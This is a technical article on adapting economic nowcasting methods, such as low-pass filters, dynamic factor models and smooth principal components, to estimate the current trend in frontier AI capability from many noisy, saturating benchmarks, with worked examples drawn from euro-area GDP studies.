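# Nowcasting the Slow Trend in Frontier AI Capability from Many Benchmarks

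## The trend to be estimated and the tools for estimating it

Nowcasting is estimating the current value of something that people measure only late or never measure directly. Economists developed it for economic growth, because statistical offices publish gross domestic product (GDP) only once a quarter, weeks or months after the quarter ends. AI capability poses a similar problem, except that no office publishes a figure for it. Researchers instead have dozens of benchmarks, each of which is noisy, covers a narrow range of skills and stops being informative within a few years.

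The trend to be estimated is how fast the best models are currently improving in capability, apart from jumps due to single releases and noise in single tests. Economists estimate the similar trend in economic growth by combining many monthly indicators into a few slow-moving averages. Nobody seems to have published an application of this method to AI benchmarks, so we have to judge whether it would work for them largely from its assumptions.

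### Benchmarks, the frontier and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for instance, contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains practice problems in the style of an American high-school mathematics contest. The frontier on a benchmark is the best result any released model has achieved up to a given date, so it never falls.

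The frontier does not rise smoothly either. In the scores that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has published for OTIS Mock AIME, the frontier stood at 10% in July 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini raised it to 47% in September, and o1 raised it to 73% in December. By August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, it had reached 91%. The average gain over those thirteen months was about six percentage points a month, but the frontier gained 37 points in one month, 26 in another, and nothing in eight of the thirteen.

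Scores on single tests are also noisy. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, at medium reasoning effort and 17% at high effort. The drop is presumably noise, not a sign that more reasoning made the model worse at mathematics. Settings can also change scores a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME in its default configuration and 78% with a large allowance for reasoning.

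Noise would be tolerable if each benchmark ran for decades, but benchmarks saturate, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls this a loss of discriminative power and gives the image-recognition test ImageNet as an older example, with most new models near its ceiling. GSM8K is an example for language models. GPT-4 scored 92% on it in March 2023, and GPT-4o mini scored 91% sixteen months later. Their mathematical ability still differed, since GPT-4 scored 1% on the harder OTIS problems and GPT-4o mini scored 7%.

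Benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the time as "years or even months". Either way, a single benchmark saturates too soon to measure a long trend, so any estimate has to draw on many. One way is to place all models and benchmarks on one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Another is to treat benchmarks the way economists treat monthly indicators.

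People want a *current* estimate mostly because they worry that progress could speed up sharply if AI systems come to automate AI research. Governments and companies would want to know about such a speed-up early, so even a good trend estimate would be of little use for this purpose if it arrived a year late. According to Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper's framework could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months in simulated data.

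### GDP as the model case

Economists face the same conflict between smoothness and timeliness. *New Eurocoin* (Altissimo, Cristadoro and colleagues, 2008) describes the euro area's release calendar in 2005. The preliminary GDP figure for the first quarter came out only in May, so an analyst who wanted to know about March on 20 April had GDP figures that ended in December. The gap averaged about two months over the year.

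Other statistics arrive sooner. Financial prices are available immediately, business surveys within 25 days, and industrial production after 45 to 50 days. But none of them covers the whole economy, and they often disagree. *Band-Pass Filtering with High-Dimensional Time Series* (Giovannelli, Lippi and Proietti, 2023) defines nowcasting as using this indirect but timely information to assess the economy's underlying growth rate in real time.

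GDP growth in a given quarter reflects strikes, weather and the timing of orders as well as the state of the economy. Altissimo and colleagues therefore estimate underlying growth, the part of GDP growth made up of movements that last longer than a year. In the euro-area data, this slow component accounts for about 70% of the variance of quarterly growth. Central banks care about it because interest rates act too slowly to offset shorter movements.

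### Common factors, stationarity and frequency

The method rests on three ideas from statistics.

A panel is a table of many series observed over the same months. When the series in a panel tend to move together, it is natural to suppose that a few shared influences, or common factors, drive them all. With one factor the model is

x(i,t) = λ(i) f(t) + e(i,t),

where x(i,t) is the value of series i in month t, f(t) is the common factor, λ(i) is the loading (how strongly series i responds to the factor) and e(i,t) is the idiosyncratic component, particular to that series or shared with only a few others. Nobody observes f(t), but averaging brings it out. If a hundred series have the same loading and independent noise of equal size, the noise in their average is a tenth as large as the noise in any one of them, while the factor survives intact. The first principal component is a more careful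 version of this average. Its weights are the ones that capture the most variance in the panel, subject to a fixed overall size for the weights, so series that move with the others tend to get more weight.

Averaging of this kind removes movements peculiar to one series, but not fast movements that all the series share, such as a single model release raising scores on thirty benchmarks in the same month. Removing these requires a way to distinguish fast movements from slow ones.

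That notion is simplest for a series that is covariance stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations over time do not change. The level of GDP is not stationary, because it grows, but its growth rate is, at least roughly. The frontier score on a benchmark is clearly not stationary either.

A stationary series can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with its own random size. Frequency, written θ, is measured in radians per month, so a wave of frequency θ repeats every 2π/θ months. The fastest wave visible in monthly data has frequency π and repeats every two months, while a wave of frequency π/6 repeats every twelve. The spectral density of the series gives the amount of variance at each frequency. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the variance of the series is the sum of the variances of a slow part, below a chosen cut-off frequency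 θc, and a fast part, above it.

### The ideal low-pass filter

A low-pass filter keeps the slow component and removes faster movements. The ideal one multiplies every wave slower than θc by one and every wave faster than θc by zero. To apply it one does not have to compute any waves. The inverse Fourier transform turns that rule about frequencies into a weighted average of the series over time, with weights

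w(k) = (1/2π) ∫ cos(kθ) dθ, taken from −θc to θc,

which works out to θc/π for the current month (k = 0) and sin(kθc)/(kπ) for the month k steps away, in either direction. The weights sum to one, so the filter leaves a constant series unchanged.

With a cut-off of twelve months, θc = π/6, the weights are as follows.

| Distance from the current month | Weight on each side |
|---|---|
| 0 (the current month itself) | 16.7% |
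| 1 month | 15.9% |
| 2 months | 13.8% |
| 3 months | 10.6% |
| 4 months | 6.9% |
| 5 months | 3.2% |
| 6 months | 0 |
| 7 to 11 months, together | −13.5% |
| 12 months | 0 |
| 13 to 17 months, together | 8.0% |
| All months further away, together | −3.2% |

The filter must have some negative weights to separate slow movement sharply from fast movement. An ordinary moving average with positive weights lets some fast movement through and flattens some of the slow movement. The filter's weights shrink slowly with distance, and single months three years away still get close to 1%. Strictly, the filter requires an infinitely long series.

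The filter's dependence on future months hardly matters in the middle of a long sample, but it matters a great deal at the end, where a nowcast has to use the filter. The current month has a weight of 1/6, and the remaining 5/6 is split equally between past and future, so 5/12 of the weight, about 42%, falls on months that have not happened yet. Of these, the next five months matter most.

Altissimo and colleagues measured how much the filter's error grows near the end of the sample. They generated 2,000 artificial series of 217 months with dynamics like those of euro-area GDP growth, filled the missing months with the sample mean, and compared the result with the filter applied to a much longer series. The mean squared error was 0.8% of the variance of the true slow component a year before the end of the sample, and 14% in the last month. When GDP data were two months late, as they are on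 average, the error was 45%.

GDP growth is persistent, so its recent past contains a good deal of information about its near future. For a series with no persistence, the error can be calculated from the weights alone. The squared weights sum to θc/π, or 1/6. Subtracting the current month's 1/36 and halving the remainder leaves 5/72 for the future months, which is again 5/12 of the total. So if monthly gains are unrelated, the error variance in the last month is 42% of the variance of the slow component even with no publication delay, and no forecast from the series' own past can reduce it. Monthly gains at the AI frontier are probably closer to this case than GDP growth is, because they have long runs of nothing between large jumps.

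An average that uses only past months estimates the trend at an earlier date. Year-on-year growth, which commentators often use as a measure of the trend, is such an average. Altissimo and colleagues calculate that year-on-year GDP growth lags the slow component by four and a half months.

### Two repairs

Economists have two standard ways of applying the ideal filter to a finite series. Both appeared in papers about band-pass filters, which keep movements between two cut-off frequencies. A low-pass filter is a band-pass filter whose lower cut-off is zero.

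Baxter and King (1995), in *Measuring Business Cycles*, published in final form in 1999, wanted to isolate fluctuations lasting two to eight years. Their filter cuts off the weights at a fixed distance on each side of a date and, for series with a trend, shifts the remaining weights by a constant so that they keep the right sum. The same weights apply at every date, and because they are symmetric, they do not move turning points earlier or later. The manual page for Stata's *tsfilter bk* uses quarterly US GDP to show the trade-off in choosing the distance. Three years on each side, as Baxter and King recommend, let through visible amounts of unwanted movement. Five years came closer to the ideal but shortened the filtered series by another sixteen quarters.

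Cutting the filter off after a set number of months on each side makes its length finite, but it then gives no estimate for that many months at each end of the data, so it still can't estimate the current trend. With a cutoff of three years and AI data through November 2026, the latest estimate would be for November 2023, three months before Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus.

Christiano and Fitzgerald (1999, published in 2003), in *The Band Pass Filter*, kept the estimates at the end of the series. They choose the weights on the available data that bring the result as close as possible, in mean squared error, to what the ideal filter would give with infinite data. This amounts to using a statistical model of the series to extend it forward past the end of the sample and backward to the months before it, then applying the ideal weights to the extended series. The effective weights therefore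 differ from month to month, and in the last month they fall entirely on present and past data.

The forecasts depend on the model of the series. As a shortcut, Christiano and Fitzgerald recommend treating the series as a random walk, for which the best forecast of every future month is the latest value. They call this assumption "most likely, false", but show that the shortcut is nearly optimal for US interest rates, unemployment, inflation and output. They also note that it works badly when changes in the series tend to reverse themselves.

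The trend estimate depends on the forecast used to fill the missing months. Suppose a capability measure gained one point a month for many years, then two points a month for the last twelve months. If we fill the missing months with the long-run mean of one, the filter gives a current trend of 1.54 points a month, which misses about half of the acceleration. If we fill them with the latest monthly gain of two, the filter gives 1.95, which is nearly right.

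Filling the future with the latest value adds the future's 5/12 of the weight to the latest month's own 1/6, so that a single month carries 58% of the total. The 37-point jump on OTIS Mock AIME in September 2024 would therefore have added about 22 points a month to the trend estimated that September. In October, after a month without gains, its contribution would have dropped to about 6, even though the underlying trend had not changed. Christiano and Fitzgerald warn against this shortcut for self-reversing series, such as monthly gains that spike and then fall back to zero. They advise estimating a proper time-series model first, but that takes a longer history than most benchmarks have.

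A forecast that responds quickly to a real acceleration also responds to a lucky month, and with one series there is no good way to tell them apart at the time. Even for GDP, forecasting the missing months helped only modestly. In a test on euro-area data from 1998 to 2004, Altissimo and colleagues found an error of 32% of the target's variance when they filled the missing months with the mean, and 27% when they used Christiano and Fitzgerald's method.

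### What happens to real-time estimates

The best-known evidence of how badly this can go in practice concerns the output gap, the percentage difference between an economy's output and its trend, which central banks use to judge whether the economy is overheating. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001; journal version 2002) applied eight common methods of estimating the trend to US output data as they had stood in each quarter from 1965 to 1997. They then compared the estimate an analyst would have made at the time with the estimate for the same quarter from data available in 2000.

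The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. With the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a popular method that fits a smooth curve through the series, the standard deviation was 1.65 percentage points for the final gap and 1.81 for the revisions. The correlation between real-time and final estimates was 0.49, and in 41% of quarters they had opposite signs, so an official relying on the real-time estimates would have thought the economy was below its trend when it was above, or the reverse. A large revision in one quarter usually went with a large revision in the next, so the errors did not average out over a few quarters.

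Some of the other methods had higher correlations, up to 0.89, but two of the three best by that measure got the sign wrong in almost half of all quarters because they misjudged the long-run growth rate for years.

Missing later quarters caused more of the problem than revisions to GDP, which statistical offices continue to make for years after first publishing it. Orphanides and van Norden separated the two effects by running each method on the final data, but only up to the quarter in question. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the differences due to data revisions had a standard deviation of 0.65 points, and those due to the arrival of later quarters had one of 1.59 points. This suggests that cleaner benchmark scores alone would not give a reliable current trend.

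*The Federal Reserve's output gap*, a later study of the central bank's own estimates, finds that the downward bias of the 1980s has disappeared but that revisions are still as large as the gap itself.

### Other series in place of the missing future

The missing months of a series can be estimated from other series as well as from its own past, because some economic series move before others. Firms receive orders before they produce, and managers report their expectations in surveys before either shows up in GDP. This month's orders therefore partly measure GDP growth in the coming months.

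Altissimo and colleagues build their indicator on this fact. Some of the 145 euro-area series in their panel lead GDP, some move with it and some lag it. A weighted average of all the series in a single month therefore combines information about past, present and future GDP growth, as the ideal filter does by averaging one series over many months. This means the average across series can be smooth without later data. Smooth principal components are averages with weights chosen for this purpose. Giovannelli and colleagues argue that with a large enough panel, forecast extensions become unnecessary.

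Orphanides and van Norden's results give some reason for caution about adding series. Two of their eight methods used inflation as well as output to estimate the output gap, and neither was more reliable than its counterpart without inflation. Adding inflation required six to eight more parameters, and errors in estimating them cancelled whatever inflation contributed. A large panel differs from one extra series because averaging across a hundred indicators removes noise that a single indicator brings in. But the panel's weights must also be estimated, and a short history makes them unreliable.

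For AI, the idea also requires some benchmarks that lead and others that lag, and there is some sign of this ordering. When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it scored 77% on OTIS Mock AIME and 11% on FrontierMath, so scores on the easier test had already made most of their rise while scores on the harder one had barely begun to climb. It is less clear whether the easier test is a leading indicator in the way that orders lead production. A rise on easy problems may predict a later rise on hard ones, or it may only reflect that the problems were easy.

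## How smooth principal components extract a slow trend

A smooth principal component is a weighted average of many series' values in a single month. Its weights are chosen so that as much of its variance as possible comes from slow movements that the series share. Altissimo and colleagues built such averages for the euro area. Giovannelli and colleagues later derived them from the theory of best linear prediction and applied them to 122 monthly US series.

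The method uses past data to measure how the series have moved together at different speeds and delays, finds the weighted average that would have changed most slowly, and applies the same weights to the current month. It therefore needs no future data, but it relies on the past relations between the series persisting.

### Three parts of each series

The method treats every series as the sum of three parts that are uncorrelated with one another:

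x(i,t) = φ(i,t) + ψ(i,t) + e(i,t).

φ is the slow common part, ψ the fast common part and e the idiosyncratic component. In industrial production, a recession would show up in φ, and a freezing February that also cut retail sales and construction would show up in ψ. A fire at one large plant belongs to e, and so does the decades-long decline of a single industry. That decline is slow, but few other series share it, so it counts as noise.

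Nobody can observe the three parts separately in a given month, but the method requires only their variances and covariances, which are easier to estimate. Let Γx be the covariance matrix of the whole panel, with one row and column per series, and let Γφ be the same matrix for the slow common parts alone. A weighted average z'x = z(1)x(1,t) + … + z(n)x(n,t) has a total variance of z'Γx z, of which z'Γφ z is slow and common. With the two matrices, we can calculate the share of any average's variance that is slow and common before forming the average.

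### Shocks that reach different series at different times

In the simplest factor model, every series responds to the common factor in the same month, which leaves no room for orders that move before production. As Barigozzi and Hallin recount in *Dynamic Factor Models* (2023), John Geweke relaxed this in 1977 by letting each series respond with its own delays. In 1983 Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild allowed the idiosyncratic components to be mildly correlated, which is more realistic for a panel that contains, say, both car production and steel production. The generalized dynamic factor model, which Mario Forni, Marc Hallin, Marco Lippi and Lucrezia Reichlin proposed in 2000, combines the two ideas. With a single common shock u, the common part of series i is

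b(i,0) u(t) + b(i,1) u(t−1) + … + b(i,s) u(t−s).

A leading series puts most of its weight on the newest shock, and a lagging series puts it on older ones.

Such a panel has q different shocks and r separate common movements visible within a single month, where this month's shock and last month's count as two. If every shock can act for s months after it arrives, r = q(s + 1). For the euro area, Altissimo and colleagues estimated q = 2 and r = 12, which would fit two kinds of shock whose effects are spread over six months. The method depends on r being larger than q, which lets an average across series stand in for an average across months.

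### Estimating the slow covariance matrix

Past covariances are a guide to the present only if they are stable, so the first step is to make every series roughly stationary. Altissimo and colleagues used monthly changes in the logarithm, which are close to percentage growth rates, for 110 of their 145 series, and simple monthly changes for nine interest rates. They left the other 26 series unchanged, 25 of which were surveys. Giovannelli and colleagues differenced some series twice, using the change in the growth rate for consumer prices and the money supply.

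Altissimo and colleagues also removed seasonal patterns and replaced any value more than five standard deviations from its series' mean with the average of the remaining values. They then shifted each series so that its latest published value lined up with the current month. For example, a production figure published two months late is treated as this month's figure. The shift makes late series lag the others, which is harmless in itself because the method estimates all leads and lags from the shifted data. Finally, they subtracted each series' mean and divided by its standard deviation.

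The next step is to estimate the covariance of every pair of series at every delay: this month's production with this month's orders, with last month's orders, and so on. Let Γ(k) be the matrix of covariances at a delay of k months. With 122 series it has 14,884 entries. The spectral density matrix reorganizes these covariances by frequency:

S(θ) = (1/2π) Σ [1 − |k|/(M+1)] Γ(k) e^(−iθk), with k running from −M to M,

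where the i in the exponent is the square root of −1. The diagonal of S(θ) gives the variance of each series at frequency θ. The other entries are complex numbers. The size of such a number measures how strongly two series move together at that frequency, and its angle measures how far one leads the other.

The factor in square brackets is the Bartlett window. Covariances at long delays are noisier because they are estimated from fewer pairs of months, so the window reduces the weight linearly as the delay grows. Giovannelli and colleagues set M to 20, which gives a delay of ten months about half weight and a delay of 21 months none. A larger M would separate neighbouring frequencies more sharply but add noise.

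The method then separates common from idiosyncratic variation, one frequency at a time. Each eigenvector of S(θ) is a set of weights for averaging the series, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that average at frequency θ. Keeping only the q largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors gives an estimate of the common variation. The averages weighted by these eigenvectors are called dynamic principal components.

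Dynamic components can shift series in time before averaging them because their weights are complex numbers. Forni, Hallin and colleagues (2003), in *The Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, show why this helps with a small example. One series equals u(t) plus noise, another equals u(t−1) plus noise, and the shock u and both noises have the same variance. If we average the two series in the same month, we get as much noise as signal. If we first delay the leading series by a month, the two signals coincide, and the noise has half the variance of the signal.

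But the aligned average measures last month's shock, which is no use for a nowcast. More generally, dynamic components combine past, present and future values, so at the end of the sample they need data that aren't available yet, as the ideal low-pass filter does. Forni and colleagues therefore use dynamic components only to estimate covariances, from which they choose weights for averaging current values. Altissimo and colleagues adopted this two-step design.

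To get Γφ, it remains to add up the common part of S(θ) over the slow frequencies. Giovannelli and colleagues compute S(θ) at 151 equally spaced frequencies between −π and π, of which 25 lie within π/6 of zero. The sum over those 25, times the spacing of 2π/151, is the slow covariance matrix. (Their paper prints an average over the 25 frequencies instead. This makes the slow shares below come out about 4% too small but does not affect the weights.)

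There is another way to see what this sum does. If we kept all the eigenvalues, it would be approximately

Γφ = Σ w(k) [1 − |k|/(M+1)] Γ(k),

where the w(k) are the weights of the ideal low-pass filter. So the method applies the filter to the covariances and not to the data, where it would lack future months at the end of the series. A covariance at a delay of five months has no such gap, because every pair of months five apart, anywhere in the sample, helps to estimate it.

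For a single series, the formula effectively measures persistence. If the series is uncorrelated with its own past, only the k = 0 term is nonzero, and one sixth of the variance is slow. If its correlation with its past values falls by a fifth with each additional month of lag, 75% of the variance is slow, ignoring the window.

### The average with the largest slow share

The first smooth principal component has the weights z that maximize the slow share of variance,

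z'Γφ z / z'Γx z.

Doubling all the weights leaves this ratio unchanged, so we can fix the total variance z'Γx z at one and maximize the slow variance z'Γφ z. With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

Γφ z = μ Γx z.

This is a generalized eigenproblem, which standard software solves directly. Multiplying both sides by z' shows that μ equals the slow share of the resulting average, so we want the solution with the largest μ. The solution with the next largest μ gives the slowest average among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

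Ordinary principal components solve Γx z = μz instead, so all variance counts equally, whether it is slow or fast, common or not. Suppose a panel has two uncorrelated series. Series A has a variance of 4, of which 1 is slow and common, and series B has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is slow and common.

| Average | Total variance | Slow common variance | Slow share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 | 1 | 25% |
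| A and B, equal weights | 2.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| B alone | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |

The first ordinary principal component is A, because A varies most. The first smooth one is B, because adding any A would lower the share.

Ordinary principal components favor A only because of its units. Standardizing the two series would give them equal variances, and neither would be favored. But smooth and ordinary components also differ on standardized series when these are correlated. Suppose C is the sum of a slow common movement and a fast one of equal variance, and D is the same fast movement alone. After standardization, the first ordinary component weights C and D equally. The fast movements then reinforce each other, and only 15% of the variance of the average is slow, compared with 50% for C by itself. The smooth component subtracts D from C in the proportion that cancels the fast movement, leaving only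 the slow one. A series with no slow movement of its own can therefore help extract the trend when it is given a negative weight.

Giovannelli and colleagues derive an equivalent procedure. The first step is to compute all the ordinary principal components of the panel and rescale each to a variance of one, so that none dominates because of its size. The second is to run another principal component analysis on the slow common covariances of the rescaled components.

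The rescaling fails if any component has zero variance, which always happens when the panel has more series than months. Even with fewer series, components with tiny estimated variances make the weights erratic. Forni and colleagues met a similar problem in simulations, since their own eigenproblem requires the covariance matrix of the idiosyncratic components. They found that setting all covariances between idiosyncratic components to zero clearly improved forecasts in panels with many series relative to their length, even when some of the true covariances were not zero. They explain that the number of spurious covariances grows with the square of the number of series, while the harm from ignoring the real ones grows only in proportion to the number of series. The same fix should work for smooth components, because Altissimo and colleagues compute Γx as the sum of an estimated common matrix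 and an estimated idiosyncratic one.

### From smooth components to a growth rate

The average z'x has no natural unit. To turn it into a growth rate, Giovannelli and colleagues assume that monthly GDP growth is a constant plus a weighted sum of the smooth components, plus an error:

growth(t) = m + ϑ'f(t) + ε(t),

where f(t) contains the smooth components for month t and ϑ their coefficients. Quarterly GDP growth is approximately a weighted sum of five monthly growth rates with weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. Giovannelli and colleagues apply these weights to the smooth components as well, keep every third month, and estimate ϑ from quarterly data.

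This regression uses only slow movements. A Fourier transform splits GDP growth and the components into waves, and the regression uses only those below a cut-off frequency, so that strikes and weather in the GDP data do not disturb the coefficients. A one-year wave spans 12 monthly observations but only four quarterly ones, so a cut-off of π/6 in monthly data corresponds to π/2 in quarterly data. The paper prints π/6 for the quarterly regression too, which, taken literally, would restrict it to waves longer than three years. The difference affects only the coefficients ϑ, not the smooth components.

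Altissimo and colleagues compute the same kind of estimate slightly differently. They estimate the covariances between quarterly GDP growth and the smooth components at all monthly leads and lags, convert them to the frequency domain, and sum over frequencies below π/6. This gives the covariance of each component with the slow part of GDP growth, which they use to compute the best linear prediction of that slow part.

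The method also requires choosing how many smooth components to use. Altissimo and colleagues started with one and added more until the fit matched that of a regression on twelve ordinary components. They measured fit by R², the fraction of the variance of slow GDP growth that the indicator accounts for, excluding the first and last year of the sample.

| Number of components | R², smooth | R², ordinary |
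|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.79 | not reported |
| 12 | not reported | 0.77 |

The final regression uses six smooth components. The first smooth component fits GDP worse than the first ordinary one does. The method chooses the weights without using GDP, so the slowest shared movement in a panel need not be the one that matters most for growth. The regression links the components to growth by combining several of them.

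AI capability has no official series to regress on, so one would have to choose a target or accept an index in arbitrary units.

### Why values from a single month can be smooth

A panel with leads and lags can stand in for later data because it contains the same shock at several ages.

Take eleven series that respond to one unpredictable monthly shock with delays of zero, one, two and so on up to ten months, and ignore idiosyncratic noise. Each series by itself jumps about with no persistence, and only 17% of its variance is slow. But the average of all eleven in a single month is

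[u(t) + u(t−1) + … + u(t−10)] / 11,

which is an eleven-month moving average of the shock. It is 91% slow. The weights that solve the eigenproblem favour the middle of the range over its ends and raise the share to about 97%.

Suppose GDP growth responds to the same shock with a delay of five months. The shocks that will move GDP over the next five months are then already visible in the five series that lead it. The ideal filter gives the current month a weight of 16.7%, so we give that weight to the series that moves together with GDP. We give 15.9% to each of the series one month ahead and one month behind, and continue outward in the same way. This reproduces the middle of the filter exactly and omits only the small weights more than five months away. The error variance is about 10% of the variance of slow GDP growth, compared with 42% for an analyst who has only GDP data, even if the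 data arrive without delay.

The result depends on when GDP responds relative to the other series. If GDP responded first, the same average, however smooth, would describe growth five months ago. Altissimo and colleagues therefore call leading variables crucial for a good estimate at the end of the sample. They chose their series from a much larger collection for their long histories, early release and high correlation with GDP growth.

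One leading series is not enough, either, because real series contain idiosyncratic noise that only averaging over many series with similar timing removes. *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models* (2023) simulates a panel in which a single shock produces one movement common to all the series and a second that affects only the first ten. Ordinary principal components fail to recover the common part of the panel however many one uses, whereas dynamic components converge to it as the panel grows. Smooth components, like ordinary ones, average values from a single month, so they should fail in the same way. If only a handful of series respond early, noise hides most of their early warning.

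The delays can also vary too much for a fixed number of ordinary components to capture exactly. *High-dimensional dynamic factor models* (2022) describes a panel in which the effect of a shock fades at a different rate in each series, so no finite number r of common movements can describe the panel exactly. Dynamic components can still handle it, but they need data from both before and after the month in question. A nowcast has no later data, so it has to use a finite r as an approximation.

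### Comparison with ordinary principal components

James Stock and Mark Watson showed in 2002 that ordinary principal components recover the common factors as the numbers of series and months both grow. Their procedure is much simpler because it requires only the principal components of Γx and a regression of the target on them, with no spectral density and no choice of q or M.

In theory, the first r smooth components and the first r ordinary ones describe the same r common movements, so a regression on all r of either kind gives the same nowcast. The advantage of smooth components is that they are ordered from slowest to fastest, so one can keep the slow ones and drop the others, as Altissimo and colleagues did when they kept six out of twelve.

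In the euro-area panel, the first ordinary principal component was fairly smooth, but it accounted for less than half of the variance of slow GDP growth and systematically lagged it. Every later component contained large short-run swings. Adding just the second to the indicator removed almost all of its smoothness. An indicator built from all twelve ordinary components fitted about as well as the one built from smooth components, but was visibly more jagged. In the US test, too, the smooth components came closer to slow growth than the ordinary ones did.

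Estimating covariances by frequency also helps when series respond to the same shock at different times. Forni and colleagues consider a panel where half the series respond at once and the other half a month later. Ordinary principal components treat the two halves as responding to different factors and average each separately. Dynamic components align the halves and average over the entire panel, which cuts the error in the estimated common covariances by half. Much of this gain, but not all, disappears when one returns to averaging current values.

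Forni and colleagues expect the gain from their method to be largest when series differ a lot in both timing and noise. They also simulated a panel in which one factor reaches every series in the same month. With 20 series and 100 months, their method and ordinary components both had a forecast error equal to 80% of the variance of the common part. With 100 series and 50 months, their method did very slightly worse. So if benchmarks all respond to progress at the same time, the method would improve little on ordinary components. Forni and colleagues suggest first checking the correlations between series at different lags.

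### When the estimate converges on the truth

An estimator is consistent if its error vanishes as the data grow. Giovannelli and colleagues prove that their estimate of the slow common part is consistent as the number of series goes to infinity, assuming that the panel is covariance stationary and that two further conditions hold.

Assumption 1 defines the difference between the common and idiosyncratic parts. As the panel grows, the q largest eigenvalues of the common part's spectral density must grow without limit at almost every frequency, and so must the r largest eigenvalues of its covariance matrix. This means new series must keep adding evidence on each of the r common movements. The eigenvalues of the idiosyncratic part must stay below a fixed bound. The idiosyncratic variance of an equally weighted average of n series is then at most a constant divided by n, so it shrinks to zero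 as n grows. This bound allows mild correlation between a few neighbouring series, but it rules out a block of near-copies that keeps growing with the panel, because the block's shared movement would itself become a common factor.

The remaining parts of Assumption 1 are technical. The leading eigenvalues must be distinct, and no combination of idiosyncratic components may have a variance that falls to zero.

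Assumption 2 requires the r common dimensions to divide into rφ slow ones and rψ fast ones, with at least one of each. The variance in each dimension must again grow without limit as the panel grows. If the slow and fast movements occupy separate dimensions, some set of weights cancels all the fast movements, just as subtracting D from C did. The slow shares μ of the first rφ components then approach one, and the estimation error goes to zero.

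This condition is demanding. Giovannelli and colleagues assume in their proof that only rφ eigenvalues of Γφ grow with the panel, which is false when every dimension mixes slow and fast movement, as in the eleven delayed series. If we added thousands of noisy series with the same eleven delays, the noise would average out, but the best slow share would remain at 97% and the error for GDP at 10%. To do better, we would need series with longer delays. It therefore seems best to read the theorem as describing an ideal case and to use the estimated μ to measure how close a given panel comes to it.

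Consistency as the number of series grows also assumes that the covariance matrices are known, but in practice they have to be estimated from a limited number of months. Forni and colleagues' proof for their own estimator therefore requires both the number of months and the number of series to grow. Giovannelli and colleagues approximate the precision of the estimated spectral density by giving it T/M degrees of freedom, where T is the number of months. In their real-time test T is 241 and M is 20, so twenty years of monthly data provide about twelve degrees of freedom at each frequency, regardless of the number of series.

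Assumption 2 fails completely if there is only one common dimension, since it cannot be divided into a slow one and a fast one. Every series is then λ(i)f(t) plus noise, and every weighted average is a multiple of f(t) plus noise, so no choice of weights can make an average slower than f(t). A larger panel would measure f(t) more accurately, but a sudden jump in f(t) would still appear in the average at full size. This could well be the case for benchmark scores if they mostly reflect a single general capability.

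## How well the method tracked economic growth

Smooth principal components beat the obvious alternatives in two tests, one on the euro area and one on the United States. The margin was wide in the euro area, but that test covers less than six years. Over 39 years of US data, their mean squared error was only 12% smaller than that of ordinary principal components. Neither test includes the Covid-19 pandemic, when the published euro-area indicator went badly wrong.

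### The euro-area test

Altissimo and colleagues call their indicator New Eurocoin. Its panel runs from June 1987 to June 2005 and contains 145 series. Industrial production indexes are the largest group, with 41 series. Another 25 come from surveys of firms and consumers, 24 cover prices and 14 are demand indicators. The rest cover interest rates, trade, money, labour markets and financial prices.

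Altissimo and colleagues scored the nowcasts against GDP growth smoothed with the ideal low-pass filter, using all the data up to June 2005. They treated the result as the true value only up to June 2004, because the filter is unreliable near the end of the sample. For each month from November 1998, they computed the indicator from the data that would have been published by then. They compared it with three other methods, using the same data: the filter with missing months set to the mean, Christiano and Fitzgerald's version of the filter, and a regression on twelve ordinary principal components.

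| Method | Nowcast error | Revision after one month | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Eurocoin | 13% | 0.5% | 88% |
| Ordinary components | 21% | 11.6% | 62% |
| Filter with forecasts | 27% | 13.3% | 66% |
| Filter padded with the mean | 32% | 6.1% | 63% |

The errors and revisions are mean squares, as a percentage of the target's variance. The last column shows how often the method correctly identified whether slow growth had risen or fallen in the latest month. Random guessing would be right half the time.

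New Eurocoin's clearest advantages are in direction and revisions. Its nowcast error is also lower than that of ordinary components, but this may be luck. Altissimo and colleagues point out that the two methods should be about equally accurate by construction, and attribute the difference to the particular years tested. All four errors are measured against the variance of growth over the whole sample, and they look smaller than they otherwise would because growth stayed closer to its average in the test years.

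The test was not fully realistic. Altissimo and colleagues could not obtain the figures as first published for most series, so they used the versions available in September 2005. This may not matter much, since Orphanides and van Norden found that data revisions caused less error in estimates of the US output gap than the lack of data for later quarters did. Altissimo and colleagues' use of hindsight in designing the method is probably a bigger problem. They chose six smooth components based on the fit over the whole sample, including the test years, and picked series partly for their high correlation with GDP growth, apparently over the same period.

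### Turning points

A central bank often cares more about whether growth has started to rise or fall than about the exact growth rate. The target turned upwards three times and downwards three times in the test period.

Altissimo and colleagues set a strict rule for signals so that small fluctuations in the estimates would not count. To signal an upturn, last month's estimate must show two consecutive falls, and this month's estimate must show a fall followed by a rise. The signal is correct if the target turned upwards within two months of the date the signal indicates. The rule delays detection, so a turn in March shows up only once April's value is available, around 20 May.

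New Eurocoin caught all six turning points and gave two false alarms. Ordinary components also caught all six, but gave fourteen false alarms. The filter with forecasts caught two turning points, and the filter padded with the mean caught one. This comparison is the best evidence that smoothness is useful in practice, though six turning points is a small sample. A method that catches only 60% of turning points would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

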